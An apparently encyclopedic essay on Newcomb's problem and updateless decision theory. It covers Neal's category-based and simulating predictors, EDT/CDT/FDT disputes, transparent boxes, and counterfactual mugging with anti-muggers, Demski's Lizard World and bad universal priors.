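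Collecting the data would take money and "flexible ethical principles". People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so the predictor must convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem, which means faking a track record. If the predictor can't reach the claimed accuracy on that sample, it tries again with a new sample and a lower claim. Once the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve, the predictor can truthfully describe a real record to later participants. In the terms of the previous section, the predictor is searching for a calibrated version of the problem. Neal admits that the search might fail because every claim above 50% could turn out to be too high, but he thinks this is unlikely.

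Nobody seems to have carried out the scheme, but a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took only the large box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no program. With stakes of about a dollar, 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because they picked the rule using data from the same 40 people.

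Whether condition (k) holds depends on what participants know about the categories:

- Someone who knows their own group and the predictor's rule learns nothing more from choosing. In the large group of the worked example, the box is full with probability 13.9% whatever the person does, so EDT recommends both boxes.
- Someone who knows all the percentages but not their own group satisfies condition (k) exactly. Taking one box raises their probability of being in the small group, where every box is full, from 20% to 73%. This kind of ignorance is plausible if the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants.
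- Someone who knows their own group, but has no idea how its members choose, satisfies the condition exactly if the groups are equally large and nothing else distinguishes them. With unequal groups the match is only rough. When the overall accuracy is 70% and the groups contain 80% and 20% of people, Neal calculates that members of the large group should put the accuracy at 71.7% and members of the small group at 63.1%.

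Private traits have a similar effect. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the predictor is 70% accurate, and participants also know whether they have a trait that one person in five has and the predictor ignores. Those with the trait should put the predictor's accuracy for them at 56.2%, and those without it at about 73.5%. These figures assume that participants start with no idea how common one-boxing is in any of the groups. Stronger prior opinions can move the estimates further from the predictor's overall accuracy. In the most lopsided case Neal tabulates, members of the small group should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if they take one box but only 0.287 if they take both.

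Bermúdez therefore gets an ordinary mechanism and an explanation of how a rational person could end up with the required probabilities, which is most of what he asked for. But the explanation relies on ignorance. The published record becomes the agent's own probability when the agent knows nothing that sets it apart from the other people in the record, and real people know a lot about themselves. Neal argues that a predictor could reduce this problem by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow. He also says his argument needs only a case we can easily imagine, since he wants to know what would be rational in it.

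### How much of the verdict comes from the payoffs

Even in the lopsided case, EDT recommends taking one box with the standard payoffs. The average of 0.769 and 0.287 is 0.528, which is well below 70% but above the threshold of 0.5005. With payoffs of 10 to 1, the threshold rises to 0.55, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

A simpler example, which is this reference's own and not Neal's, isolates the effect. An agent reads that the predictor has been right 90% of the time. It gives credence w to the record applying to people like itself. Otherwise, it thinks, the forecast has nothing to do with its choice, and the box is full with some probability f. It does not regard its choice as evidence about which of these is true. Then

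P(full | one box) = 0.9w + (1 − w)f

P(full | both boxes) = 0.1w + (1 − w)f

The difference is 0.8w, whatever f is. EDT recommends one box when 0.8w × M is greater than K, which gives these thresholds:

| Large prize to small prize | EDT takes one box if accuracy exceeds | With a 90% record, EDT takes one box if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 (standard) | 0.5005 | 0.00125 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.505 | 0.0125 |
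| 10 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

With the standard payoffs, an EDT agent would take both boxes only if it were more than 99.8% sure that the predictor's record did not apply to it. Few agents with a broad prior would be that sure about an unfamiliar predictor, so EDT still recommends taking one box under nearly any realistic doubt. This result depends on the author's choice to make one prize a thousand times the other. If the ratio were 10 to 1, an EDT agent that gave the record a 10% chance of applying would take both boxes. CDT takes both boxes in all of these cases.

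A broad prior may also include worlds in which the predictor tends to fill the box for people who take both. If the agent gives credence v to a predictor that is wrong 90% of the time, the condition becomes w − v > 0.00125. A record of successes then helps mainly by making w larger than v, and an agent with no evidence either way would have no reason to leave the $1,000.

An EDT agent's choice also depends on what it has already learned about other people. Neal works this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each let a $1,000,000 payment to the other go through or cancel it and take $1,000 for herself. Alice thinks of herself and Sue as typical of the same population, so her own choice is one more observation of how such people behave. If the cases she has already seen are evenly split between cooperation and defection, EDT recommends cooperating as long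 as she has seen fewer than about 1,000. After that, her own choice changes her estimate of how likely Sue is to cooperate by too little to justify giving up the $1,000. With payoffs of 10 to 1, the limit is about nine cases. An EDT agent that has seen enough other people choose can therefore defect, as CDT recommends.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal accepts that EDT recommends one box when his category-based predictor satisfies condition (k). He thinks the recommendation is wrong, and his figures show why someone might agree. In the large group, the box is full 13.9% of the time whichever choice people make, so one-boxers average $139,000 and two-boxers $140,000. In the small group, the box is always full, and the averages are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Two-boxers do better by $1,000 in each group, yet across the whole population one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000,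 because most one-boxers come from the small group. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. When asked "Why ain'cha rich?", two-boxers can answer that most of them belong to the large group, and that taking one box would not have moved them to the small one.

Neal approaches the problem in stages to make the causal reasoning easier to see. He begins with a version of the Smoking Lesion in which everyone wants to smoke and the lesion works by changing people's decision rules. The lesion causes no craving that an agent could notice, so the tickle defence is unavailable and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is still the sensible choice, as it is in the ordinary version.

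He then describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on whether most people in the population take one box. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and they consider the two equally likely. Someone who takes one box and sees herself as typical should now give the higher share a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

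EDT therefore recommends one box, as in the standard problem. But here the boxes are full for everyone or empty for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to leave with far more than two-boxers expect to, but only because each agent treats their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

In the standard problem with categories, the causes are harder to picture. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps skill at bowling. Any of these might connect a participant's choice to the predictor's data, and the participant does not know which. Neal argues that taking both boxes would be right if the participant knew the connections, whatever they were, so it is also right when the participant does not. He suspects that uncertainty about the causes leads people into what Shafir and Tversky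 called "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though their choice could influence something already settled.

The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010, using a gene that determines both the forecast and people's inclinations. Suppose a participant can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. Pollock thinks she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both now and save the money. Neal agrees, and adds that in the corresponding lesion case EDT would seem to recommend buying the test and then smoking regardless, which he finds clearly irrational. This last point looks weaker to me. With an 80% accurate predictor, taking one box immediately has an expected value of $800,000 under EDT. Buying the test and then taking both boxes is worth $500 plus $1,000,000 times the probability of a full box given the purchase. EDT would recommend the test only if that probability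 were above 79.95%, and nothing in the story guarantees that buying the test is nearly as good a sign of a full box as taking one box is.

### What an evidentialist can reply

*Two-boxing is irrational* begins its case for one-boxing with the agent's own conditional probabilities. A participant who trusts the predictor has a very high credence in getting the million if she takes one box, and an evidentialist can add that condition (k) makes this credence correct. If the participant knew her group, EDT would recommend both boxes, as Neal does. By hypothesis she does not know it, so the comparison within each group uses information she lacks, and nothing else she knows distinguishes her from the people whose average winnings were $770,000 and $231,000.

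Ahmed replies to Pollock that the agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards, so she faces two different decisions and can reasonably choose differently. Insisting that the change does not matter because her causal knowledge is the same would assume that EDT is false. I think this is the best answer available to evidentialists, and Neal's sequence of examples does not refute it. But someone who accepts it should probably also abstain in his version of the Smoking Lesion and take one box in the impersonal problem, where everyone who does so is certain to end up $1,000 worse off than if they had taken both.

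Evidentialists can also attack the principle that an act must be right if it is better however things outside the agent's control turn out. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses one of Ahmed's examples. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world made it inevitable that she would keep it down. Raising it wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She cannot affect the past, and for any fixed probability of the proposition, raising her arm is worth $9 more, so CDT in its usual forms recommends raising it. But she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it, because the proposition is then false, and certain to win $1 if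 she keeps it down.

The arm-raising bet damages the principle in its general form. It is less clear that the bet helps with Neal's predictor, because two of its four combinations are impossible, whereas every combination of choice and box contents occurs among Neal's participants. Kment proposes, as a compromise, that agents use EDT to the extent that they believe facts outside their influence determine their act, and CDT to the extent that they do not. The verdict in Newcomb's problem would then depend partly on the agent's credence in determinism, which descriptions of the puzzle normally leave out.

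UDT's verdict may also depend on how the predictor works. If UDT conditions on the agent's policy, it takes one box for the same reason as EDT. If it intervenes on the output of the agent's algorithm, the box contents change only if the forecast depends on that output. Neal raises this question about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares developed that theory with predictors in mind that build an accurate model of the agent. A predictor that looks up birthplace and height builds no such model. But its data come from earlier participants, and if some of them reasoned as the agent does, one could suppose that a different output from the agent's algorithm would have changed the data. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and leaves the question open. An agent following the version of UDT that intervenes on its algorithm's output would need to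 know how the predictor reached its 77%.

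## Transparent boxes: whether the agent can be sure of what it sees

When both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the large one is full. If it sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking the other $1,000 as well, and UDT recommends leaving it. But the agent can be sure that the large box is full only if it is certain that the boxes are real and that the predictor has finished its work. An agent with a broad prior would give some weight to other explanations of what it sees. One is that the predictor is still making its forecast, and that the agent and the boxes are part of the calculation. If the agent gives this explanation enough weight, CDT and EDT recommend leaving the $1,000, as UDT does.

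### A full box or an empty one

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the version described so far, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and credits it to Gary Drescher. Demski has used a version in which the agent sees that the large box is empty. In that version, the predictor fills the large box only for agents that would leave the small one even when the large one is empty, and so get nothing.

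With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected values are:

| Policy | Forecast concerns a full box | Forecast concerns an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Leave the small box only if the large one is full | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leave the small box only if the large one is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Always leave the small box | $990,000 | $990,000 |

In Demski's version, a UDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to face either version, it does best by always leaving the small box, since each of the two policies that depend on what it sees averages only $500,500.

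In some authors' versions, the predictor forecasts the act itself, whatever the agent sees. Neal points out that if a person leaves the small box only when the large one is full, either forecast will come true, so the prediction helps cause the choice.

### A predictor that runs a copy

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. Sorting people into categories would not be enough, because some choices depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. The predictor would have to scan the participant's brain and body, run a fast simulation of the room and the participant's upcoming deliberation, and fill the real boxes according to what the simulated participant did.

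Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Under this assumption, the simulated participant is conscious and has the same thoughts as the real one, so neither can tell which one it is. Neal's earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), notes that even a friend who seems to be in the room may not be there. Likewise, a million dollars that an agent sees in a transparent box could be absent.

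The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). People can base their choice on anything they like, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that a machine could solve it reliably only with a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the person.

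Suppose the agent sees a full large box and has credence q in being the copy. If it is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If it is the copy, leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the real large box, which gains the real agent $1,000,000. Provided the copy cares about the real agent's money, CDT recommends leaving the small box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

that is, when q is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. This assumes that the real agent takes everything it finds. If it would leave the small box beside a full one but take it beside an empty one, the copy's choice is worth $999,000 and the threshold is 1/1000.

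A broad prior also includes simulations with no real participant and no money. Neal sets these aside, though he says they would be a major concern in reality. They do not affect the comparison between the agent's options, since no choice earns anything in them. Simulations in which the predictor rewards taking both boxes do affect it, and an agent that considered them as likely as the ordinary kind would have no reason to leave the $1,000.

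### How likely the agent is to be the copy

There are two rival rules for assigning such self-locating probabilities. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, it reasons as if it were picked at random from all possible observers, so it gives more weight to worlds with more observers.

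Suppose the predictor always runs two copies, one that sees a full large box and one that sees an empty one. Counting the real agent, there are three observers, so under both assumptions an agent that has not yet looked should give probability 2/3 to being a copy. Looking changes this probability by an amount that depends on the agent's policy. If the predictor is accurate and the agent always leaves the small box, the real agent and one copy see a full box, so an agent that sees one should lower the probability to 1/2. If the agent instead always takes both, the real agent sees an empty box, so an agent that sees a full one is almost certainly a copy. This undermines an intention to take both boxes, because the surer the agent is of that intention, the surer it should be that leaving the small box would earn the million.

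The two assumptions give different probabilities when the number of copies is uncertain. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an ordinary Newcomb problem with a 75% accurate predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box according to the copy's choice. There is therefore one observer on heads, the agent, and two on tails, the agent and the copy. "Halfing", which here matches self-sampling, gives the agent a 1/4 probability of being the copy, and "thirding", which matches self-indication, gives 1/3.

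Both figures are far above 1/1001, so the disagreement doesn't change the recommendation with the standard payoffs. It would if the large prize were only 2.5 times the small one. CDT with halfing would then recommend taking both boxes, and CDT with thirding would recommend taking one, which is also the better policy as judged before the coin toss. This agreement reflects a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that when all the dependence runs through exact copies, CDT with a general form of thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance, though it may permit others as well.

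Neal assumes that there is one copy and that the agent has a probability of 1/2 of being it. Under CDT, the expected payoff of taking one box is then $499,500 higher than that of taking both, however accurate the predictor is. He concludes that CDT is right in both cases, recommending both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories and one box when it simulates them. He adds that the intuitive appeal of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor no longer supports EDT, since CDT also recommends one box there. His calculation concerns an opaque box, but an agent that sees the million and might be the copy faces the same trade-off.

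### Whether there has to be a conscious copy

A predictor that sorts people into categories doesn't run a copy of them. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the example of a predictor that knows only whether people are Scottish or English. An agent facing this predictor has no reason to suspect that it is in a simulation run to predict its choice. The simulation argument works only if the predictor is so accurate that nothing but a detailed simulation could explain its record, and Neal doubts that anyone could build such a predictor for human beings. Quantum physics rules out copying a brain's exact state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether coarser measurements would be enough.

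Computer programs are much easier to copy than people. A predictor could copy an AI system exactly, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and predict the original's choice perfectly. Neal leaves open whether the two runs would be two conscious beings or one. The suspicion of being in a test is also much less far-fetched for an AI system, because developers sometimes tell these systems that their surroundings are simulated.

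*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, rejects the argument. He says that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, and that he knows he is conscious. Neal accepts that someone who knew that the simulation had no experiences should treat it like prediction by category. A reader replied on LessWrong that if the agent can tell itself from the simulation in a way that affects its decisions, the simulation will predict those decisions badly.

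That reply does not fully settle the matter, because an unconscious simulation could still produce the words "I am conscious" and take both boxes. But the objection works only if the agent is very confident that such copies are not conscious. Suppose it would give probability 1/2 to being the copy if they were conscious, and zero otherwise. It must then be more than 99.8% sure that they are not conscious to take both boxes.

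Cooper and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement of a literal copy. If the agent believes that something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should consider that it might be that thing, however the thing works internally. They show how to assign self-locating probabilities on this basis whenever the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's probability of each act. When the forecast can jump, in some cases no reasonable assignment makes CDT's choices match the best policy. The forecast of Nozick's predictor does jump, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises at all.

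### Whose money the copy cares about

The simulated agent will never spend any money. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if he were the simulation and self-interested, he would care about his simulated self and not the one outside. Neal agrees that a copy indifferent to the person outside should decide as if it were real, because its choice matters to it only if it is real. CDT would then again recommend taking both boxes.

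But he finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it isn't the real person. He also argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future. This doesn't seem to capture ordinary selfishness, since most people care much more about their own future than about a duplicate's. But the copy needs to care only a little about the real agent. If it values the real agent's dollar at c times its own, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the real person, leaving the small box is better whenever c is above 1/1000.

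UDT depends on the same premise. A commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is "me", so a UDT agent in effect cares about its copies. The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly have selfish values that depend on that distinction, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need such values.

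### Whether the argument changes the puzzle

Neal requires that participants in a proper Newcomb problem know the set-up, including that the forecast comes before their choice. A participant who may be the simulation does not know that the forecast has already been made. Neal says that if this disqualifies the case, Newcomb problems with nearly perfect prediction are impossible.

An author who stipulates that the agent knows the large box is full can make the same complaint about the transparent version. But Demski's calibration test showed that a copy of the agent with the same certainty would sometimes be wrong.

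Giving the real agent a sign that it is real would not help. Suppose the agent knows that the real room has blue walls and the simulated room has red ones. An agent that cares about the real money would take only the large box in the red room and both boxes in the blue one, so the predictor would be wrong about it every time. The predictor can therefore be accurate only if it does not rely on such a copy or if the agent does not act on its certainty.

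### If the agent is certain

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should leave the $1,000 even if it is certain that the large box is full. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), presented in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*), an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that function, so a different output would have meant a different forecast. In the simulation argument, by contrast, the agent's act affects either the forecast or the real choice, but not both.

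Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent-box puzzle with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds a man dying in the desert, and will take him to the city only if the man will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once the man is safe, he gains nothing by paying. Many people think he should pay anyway, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is equivalent. Agents that predictably leave the $1,000 end up richer, and the two add that both CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance to leaving it if they could. An EDT agent would even pay to be blindfolded, since it expects $990,000 with an opaque box and $11,000 with a transparent one.

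The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He replies that whether FDT agents are "richer" depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who see a million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. FDT agents do better on average because they see the million more often. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but denies that it makes leaving the $1,000 rational. When a reader passed on the suggestion that the person choosing might be merely hypothetical, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. He reports, however, that many of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes agreed that their reasoning favoured taking one box even when both boxes are transparent.

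Schwarz and MacAskill also object that FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and that nobody has explained how to do this. Demski answers that UDT avoids the difficulty in puzzles like this one, because the agent only has to compare policies by their expected value under the prior.

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or the payoffs should take the option with the highest payoff. In his example, Bomb, the agent must either take the left box, which contains a bomb that will burn it to death, or pay $100 to take the empty right box. The bomb is there because a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box. Demski defends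 this as the better bet under the prior and compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who complains about a sensible bet after losing it.

The case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent that sees one knows it is real, and UDT also recommends paying the $100. If it saw a bomb, an agent that sees one can't be certain whether it is real, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply. An agent that expects to pay should then give about equal probability to being real and being simulated, and CDT recommends paying. An agent that expects to go left should be almost certain that it is simulated, since its real counterpart would almost never see a bomb, and CDT recommends going left. Both policies are ratifiable, meaning that each recommends the best act for an agent following it. When the boxes are transparent and the forecast is about what the agent does on seeing a full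 box, only leaving the $1,000 is ratifiable.

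## Counterfactual mugging when the prior contains other worlds

In the transparent-boxes puzzle, a broad prior makes the agent less sure of what it is seeing. In counterfactual mugging, a broad prior can change UDT's recommendation even if the agent is sure of everything it sees, because UDT also counts worlds the agent knows it is not in. The usual calculation has only two worlds, one for each side of the coin, and in it a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT recommends paying because nothing else in the stipulated prior depends on how the agent responds when Omega asks for $100. A broad prior also includes beings who would reward the agent for refusing.

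### The anti-mugger

Suppose that in some worlds there is no Omega but another being, the anti-mugger, who also tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega after tails. On tails it does nothing, and it never asks for money. Let m be the prior probability of a world with the mugger and a the prior probability of a world with the anti-mugger. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950m, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × a, so UDT pays only if

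4,950m > 5,000a

UDT pays only if the mugger is at least about 1% more likely than the anti-mugger. If each has a probability of one half, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $2,500, so UDT refuses.

A reader raised this idea in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, describing a being called No-mega that pays the $10,000 to agents who would refuse the mugger, without tossing a coin. If the prior gives the mugger probability m and No-mega probability a, refusing has an expected value of $10,000a, and UDT pays only if m is slightly more than twice a. CDT and EDT refuse after tails for any values of m and a.

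### Why meeting the mugger does not settle the matter

An updateful agent standing in front of Omega no longer needs to consider the anti-mugger, because its probability for the mugger's world is now close to 1. A UDT agent still does, because it evaluates policies using the values m and a had before the meeting.

A UDT agent can still respond to evidence. In one LessWrong commenter's example, there is a 75% chance that a sign will offer $5 for pressing a red button and a 25% chance that it will offer $5 for pressing a green one. An agent that sees the green sign still gives the worlds with the red sign three times as much weight, but it presses green because its response to the green sign makes no difference in those worlds. The best policy is to press whichever button the sign names, and an agent that follows this policy behaves as if it had updated.

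The anti-mugger breaks this separation between worlds because it pays according to what the agent would do on meeting Omega. The agent's policy for responding to Omega therefore affects the outcome in both worlds. An agent that meets Omega knows that it will get nothing from the anti-mugger. But it also knows that the coin did not land heads, and UDT still recommends paying because of what the agent would have gained on heads. The same reasoning can lead UDT to recommend refusing because of what the agent would have gained from the anti-mugger.

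### Choosing the whole policy at once

If the utility in each possible world depends only on how the agent responds to what it observes in that world, the agent can choose its response to each observation separately, as with the buttons. If the utility also depends on how the agent would respond to observations it doesn't make in that world, the agent has to compare whole policies. With two possible acts and n possible observations there are 2ⁿ policies, which is more than a billion for 30 observations.

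For example, a being might reward only agents that take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. An agent whose prior includes this being cannot decide what to do in Newcomb's problem without also considering the mugging. In principle, a UDT agent has to choose its responses to all possible observations together.

An agent might be able to take a shortcut by proving that every optimal policy contains a certain response, without working out the rest of the policy, although this looks very hard with a universal prior. It might also ignore beings that reward combinations of responses, on the grounds that they are much rarer than ordinary predictors. But that assumes their weight in the prior is too small, given the size of their rewards, to change the result.

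### Whether muggers are likelier than anti-muggers

IAFF-User-111 opened the forum thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* with a question about the anti-mugger. A commenter whom a later participant calls Paul replied that thought experiments normally specify the agent's prior, whereas a real agent presumably uses a broad one such as the universal prior. He thought a real agent would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

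David accepted this, but was surprised that so many people said UDT pays without mentioning the condition. Playing devil's advocate, he then wrote that in real life, other probabilities matter besides those of the mugger and the anti-mugger, and that we do not know nearly enough to tell which policy UDT would choose for a given prior. This made him doubt that UDT was useful.

Another participant thought the puzzle could exclude other beings, since Omega is supposed to be able to make the agent believe its description. David answered that Omega can do this only after the agent has met Omega. He asked why an agent that updates on the meeting should not also update on the coin. If the agent does not update, all that matters is which policy was best under the prior it had before learning anything about the world.

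David's dilemma is hard to escape. The usual calculation ignores how the coin landed but still takes Omega's offer as known, and UDT itself does not specify that starting point.

Paul did not explain why muggers should be more likely. Other LessWrong contributors have suggested a reason based on the universal prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. The anti-mugger reacts to what the agent would do on meeting the mugger, so a full description of the anti-mugger has to include the mugger's offer and something more. If this description is even one bit longer than the mugger's, the mugger is at least twice as likely and UDT pays. Against No-mega, two extra bits are enough for UDT to pay.

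This argument works well when the two beings offer similar amounts. If the anti-mugger's prize were $10 billion, its description would have to be about 20 bits longer than the mugger's for UDT to pay. The argument is also limited to beings whose description contains the mugger's. A being that rewards agents for never giving money to strangers can be described without mentioning Omega or a coin, so its description could be shorter than Omega's.

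### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes rivals of this more general kind. In its example, an agent's prior gives a 50% probability to ending up on Earth and 50% to Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with an updateful decision theory, except in its response to their own offer. That offer is a counterfactual mugging, which an updateful agent on Earth would ignore.

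Suppose the agent is certain to face counterfactual mugging if it is on Earth, and the lizards' reward is worth L dollars. Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × L. UDT therefore refuses whenever L is more than $4,950, even though the agent can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard.

A probability of one half is far more than anyone would give to Lizard World, but the example does not depend on it. If Lizard World has probability ℓ, and an agent on Earth has a probability r of being in a world with Omega's game, UDT refuses when

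L > 4,950 × r × (1 − ℓ) / ℓ

| Probability of Lizard World | Smallest reward that makes UDT refuse, if Omega's game is certain on Earth | The same, if its probability on Earth is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | $4.95 |
| 10% | $44,550 | $44.55 |
| 1% | $490,050 | $490.05 |
| 0.1% | $4,945,050 | $4,945.05 |

The less probable Omega's game is, the smaller the lizards' expected reward needs to be to outweigh it. This is awkward for UDT, because a realistic prior gives a very low probability to an honest being that tosses coins and rewards people according to what they would have done. The figures also assume that the agent loses by agreeing with the lizards only in counterfactual mugging. If the agent also expects to face transparent boxes, the lizards' reward has to make up for those losses.

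Demski concludes that whenever someone says UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, they are assuming that the prior contains no interfering worlds of this kind. He considers this a large assumption, since an agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, and broad priors give some weight to many strange worlds. (His essay also covers muggings that Omega repeats every week, and possible repairs to UDT.)

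He first stated the conclusion more strongly, writing that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably not learn, because something odd in the prior would make it obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

### Whether the strange worlds cancel out

A reader of Demski's essay objected that the lizards would have a systematic effect only if worlds that reward a given behaviour outweighed worlds that penalise it. For every lizard that rewards refusing, there might be an anti-lizard that rewards paying.

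LessWrong contributors had already used this argument against No-mega. One of them paired each imaginable being with a dual that follows the same rule with the rewards reversed, and assumed that the two were equally likely, so the expected rewards from each pair add up to zero. He exempted Omega because its dual would have to lie about its own rule, and in the puzzle the agent knows that Omega is honest.

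If the cancellation is exact, UDT pays however unlikely the mugger is. If it is only approximate, let D be the net expected gain, across all the other worlds in the prior, from being an agent that refuses. UDT then pays only if

4,950m > D

Suppose that m is one in a trillion, that beings who reward refusing and beings who reward paying each have a total probability of about one in a billion, and that each reward is worth $5,000 on average. The expected rewards from the two groups must then match to within about 0.1%, or the difference between them could outweigh the expected gain from paying the mugger.

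The universal prior does not guarantee such a close match. Reversing a rule may change the length of its shortest description by a few bits, and each bit changes its probability by a factor of two. The contributor who proposed the duals said he was uneasy about this because he could not prove that small differences would not dominate when the stakes were high.

Demski granted that he had overstated the point, but he still thinks it unlikely that everything cancels. He argues that unless someone designs the broad prior with this problem in mind, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence a UDT agent more than what it knows about the world it is in. This is a weaker claim than that the agent never learns, but it still means that nobody can work out what UDT recommends from the puzzle alone.

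### Better priors and limited computation

Another reader asked why reasonable priors would not solve the problem automatically by giving such beings very low probabilities. On this view, the lizard example shows that philosophers have more work to do on priors, and it has little to do with learning.

Demski doubts that a preference for simple hypotheses would be enough. The lizards could reward updateful behaviour in a great many worlds, so a description of Lizard World would not need the many bits it takes to single out Earth. If utility has an upper limit, spreading the reward over many worlds makes less of it depend on what the agent does on Earth, which would help UDT. Demski points out that the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents that refuse every counterfactual mugging in every other world, so an agent that paid even once on Earth would lose the whole reward.

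Limited computing power might also keep the lizards from affecting the agent's decision. A commenter argued that an agent should use its computation on worlds that are more probable and easier to think about. If the lizards have similar limits, they will probably not use theirs to think about Earth. If they have vastly more computing power, the agent cannot analyse their world, so they have little reason to try to influence it.

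This answer seems to work for beings that offer rewards to change what agents do, since an incentive is pointless if no agent considers it. But Demski's lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and would reward it whether or not the agent had thought about them. An agent that ignores them to save computation is in effect assigning them a probability of zero. That may be sensible, but the agent is then no longer following the best policy under its original broad prior.

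### Whether updateful agents are any safer

The reader who asked about reasonable priors also doubted that the problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent that gave a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples would never eat an apple. Demski calls this the heaven/hell problem and accepts that updateful agents have it.

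Results about AIXI, an agent that plans with the universal prior, suggest that the problem can be serious. The universal prior depends on which universal Turing machine defines it. In forecasting, the choice of machine changes the known bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) knew of no similar guarantee for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, even though it updates on everything it observes.

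Demski nevertheless thinks UDT is significantly worse off, because it has the lizard problem on top of the heaven/hell problem and the lizards are harder to deal with. He lists three things that can help an updateful agent with imagined afterlives:

- Evidence can lower the probability of an afterlife hypothesis.
- A simplicity prior will tend either to make the hypothesis respond sensibly to evidence or to penalise it for its longer description.
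- People can give the agent direct feedback on its estimates of how good its options are.

He argues that none of these solves the lizard problem. Evidence makes no difference, because UDT uses the prior probability of Lizard World. Simplicity does not count especially against Lizard World, and feedback about expected values does not change its prior probability.

The contrast between updateful and UDT agents is a little less sharp than this list suggests. An agent on Earth would observe the same things whether there were a God who never intervenes or no God at all, so evidence cannot lower the probability of such a God while the agent is alive. The updateful agent has to rely on simplicity and feedback instead. But Lizard World does look different from Earth, so an updateful agent that finds itself on Earth can dismiss the lizards at once, while a UDT agent with the same evidence must keep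 taking them into account.

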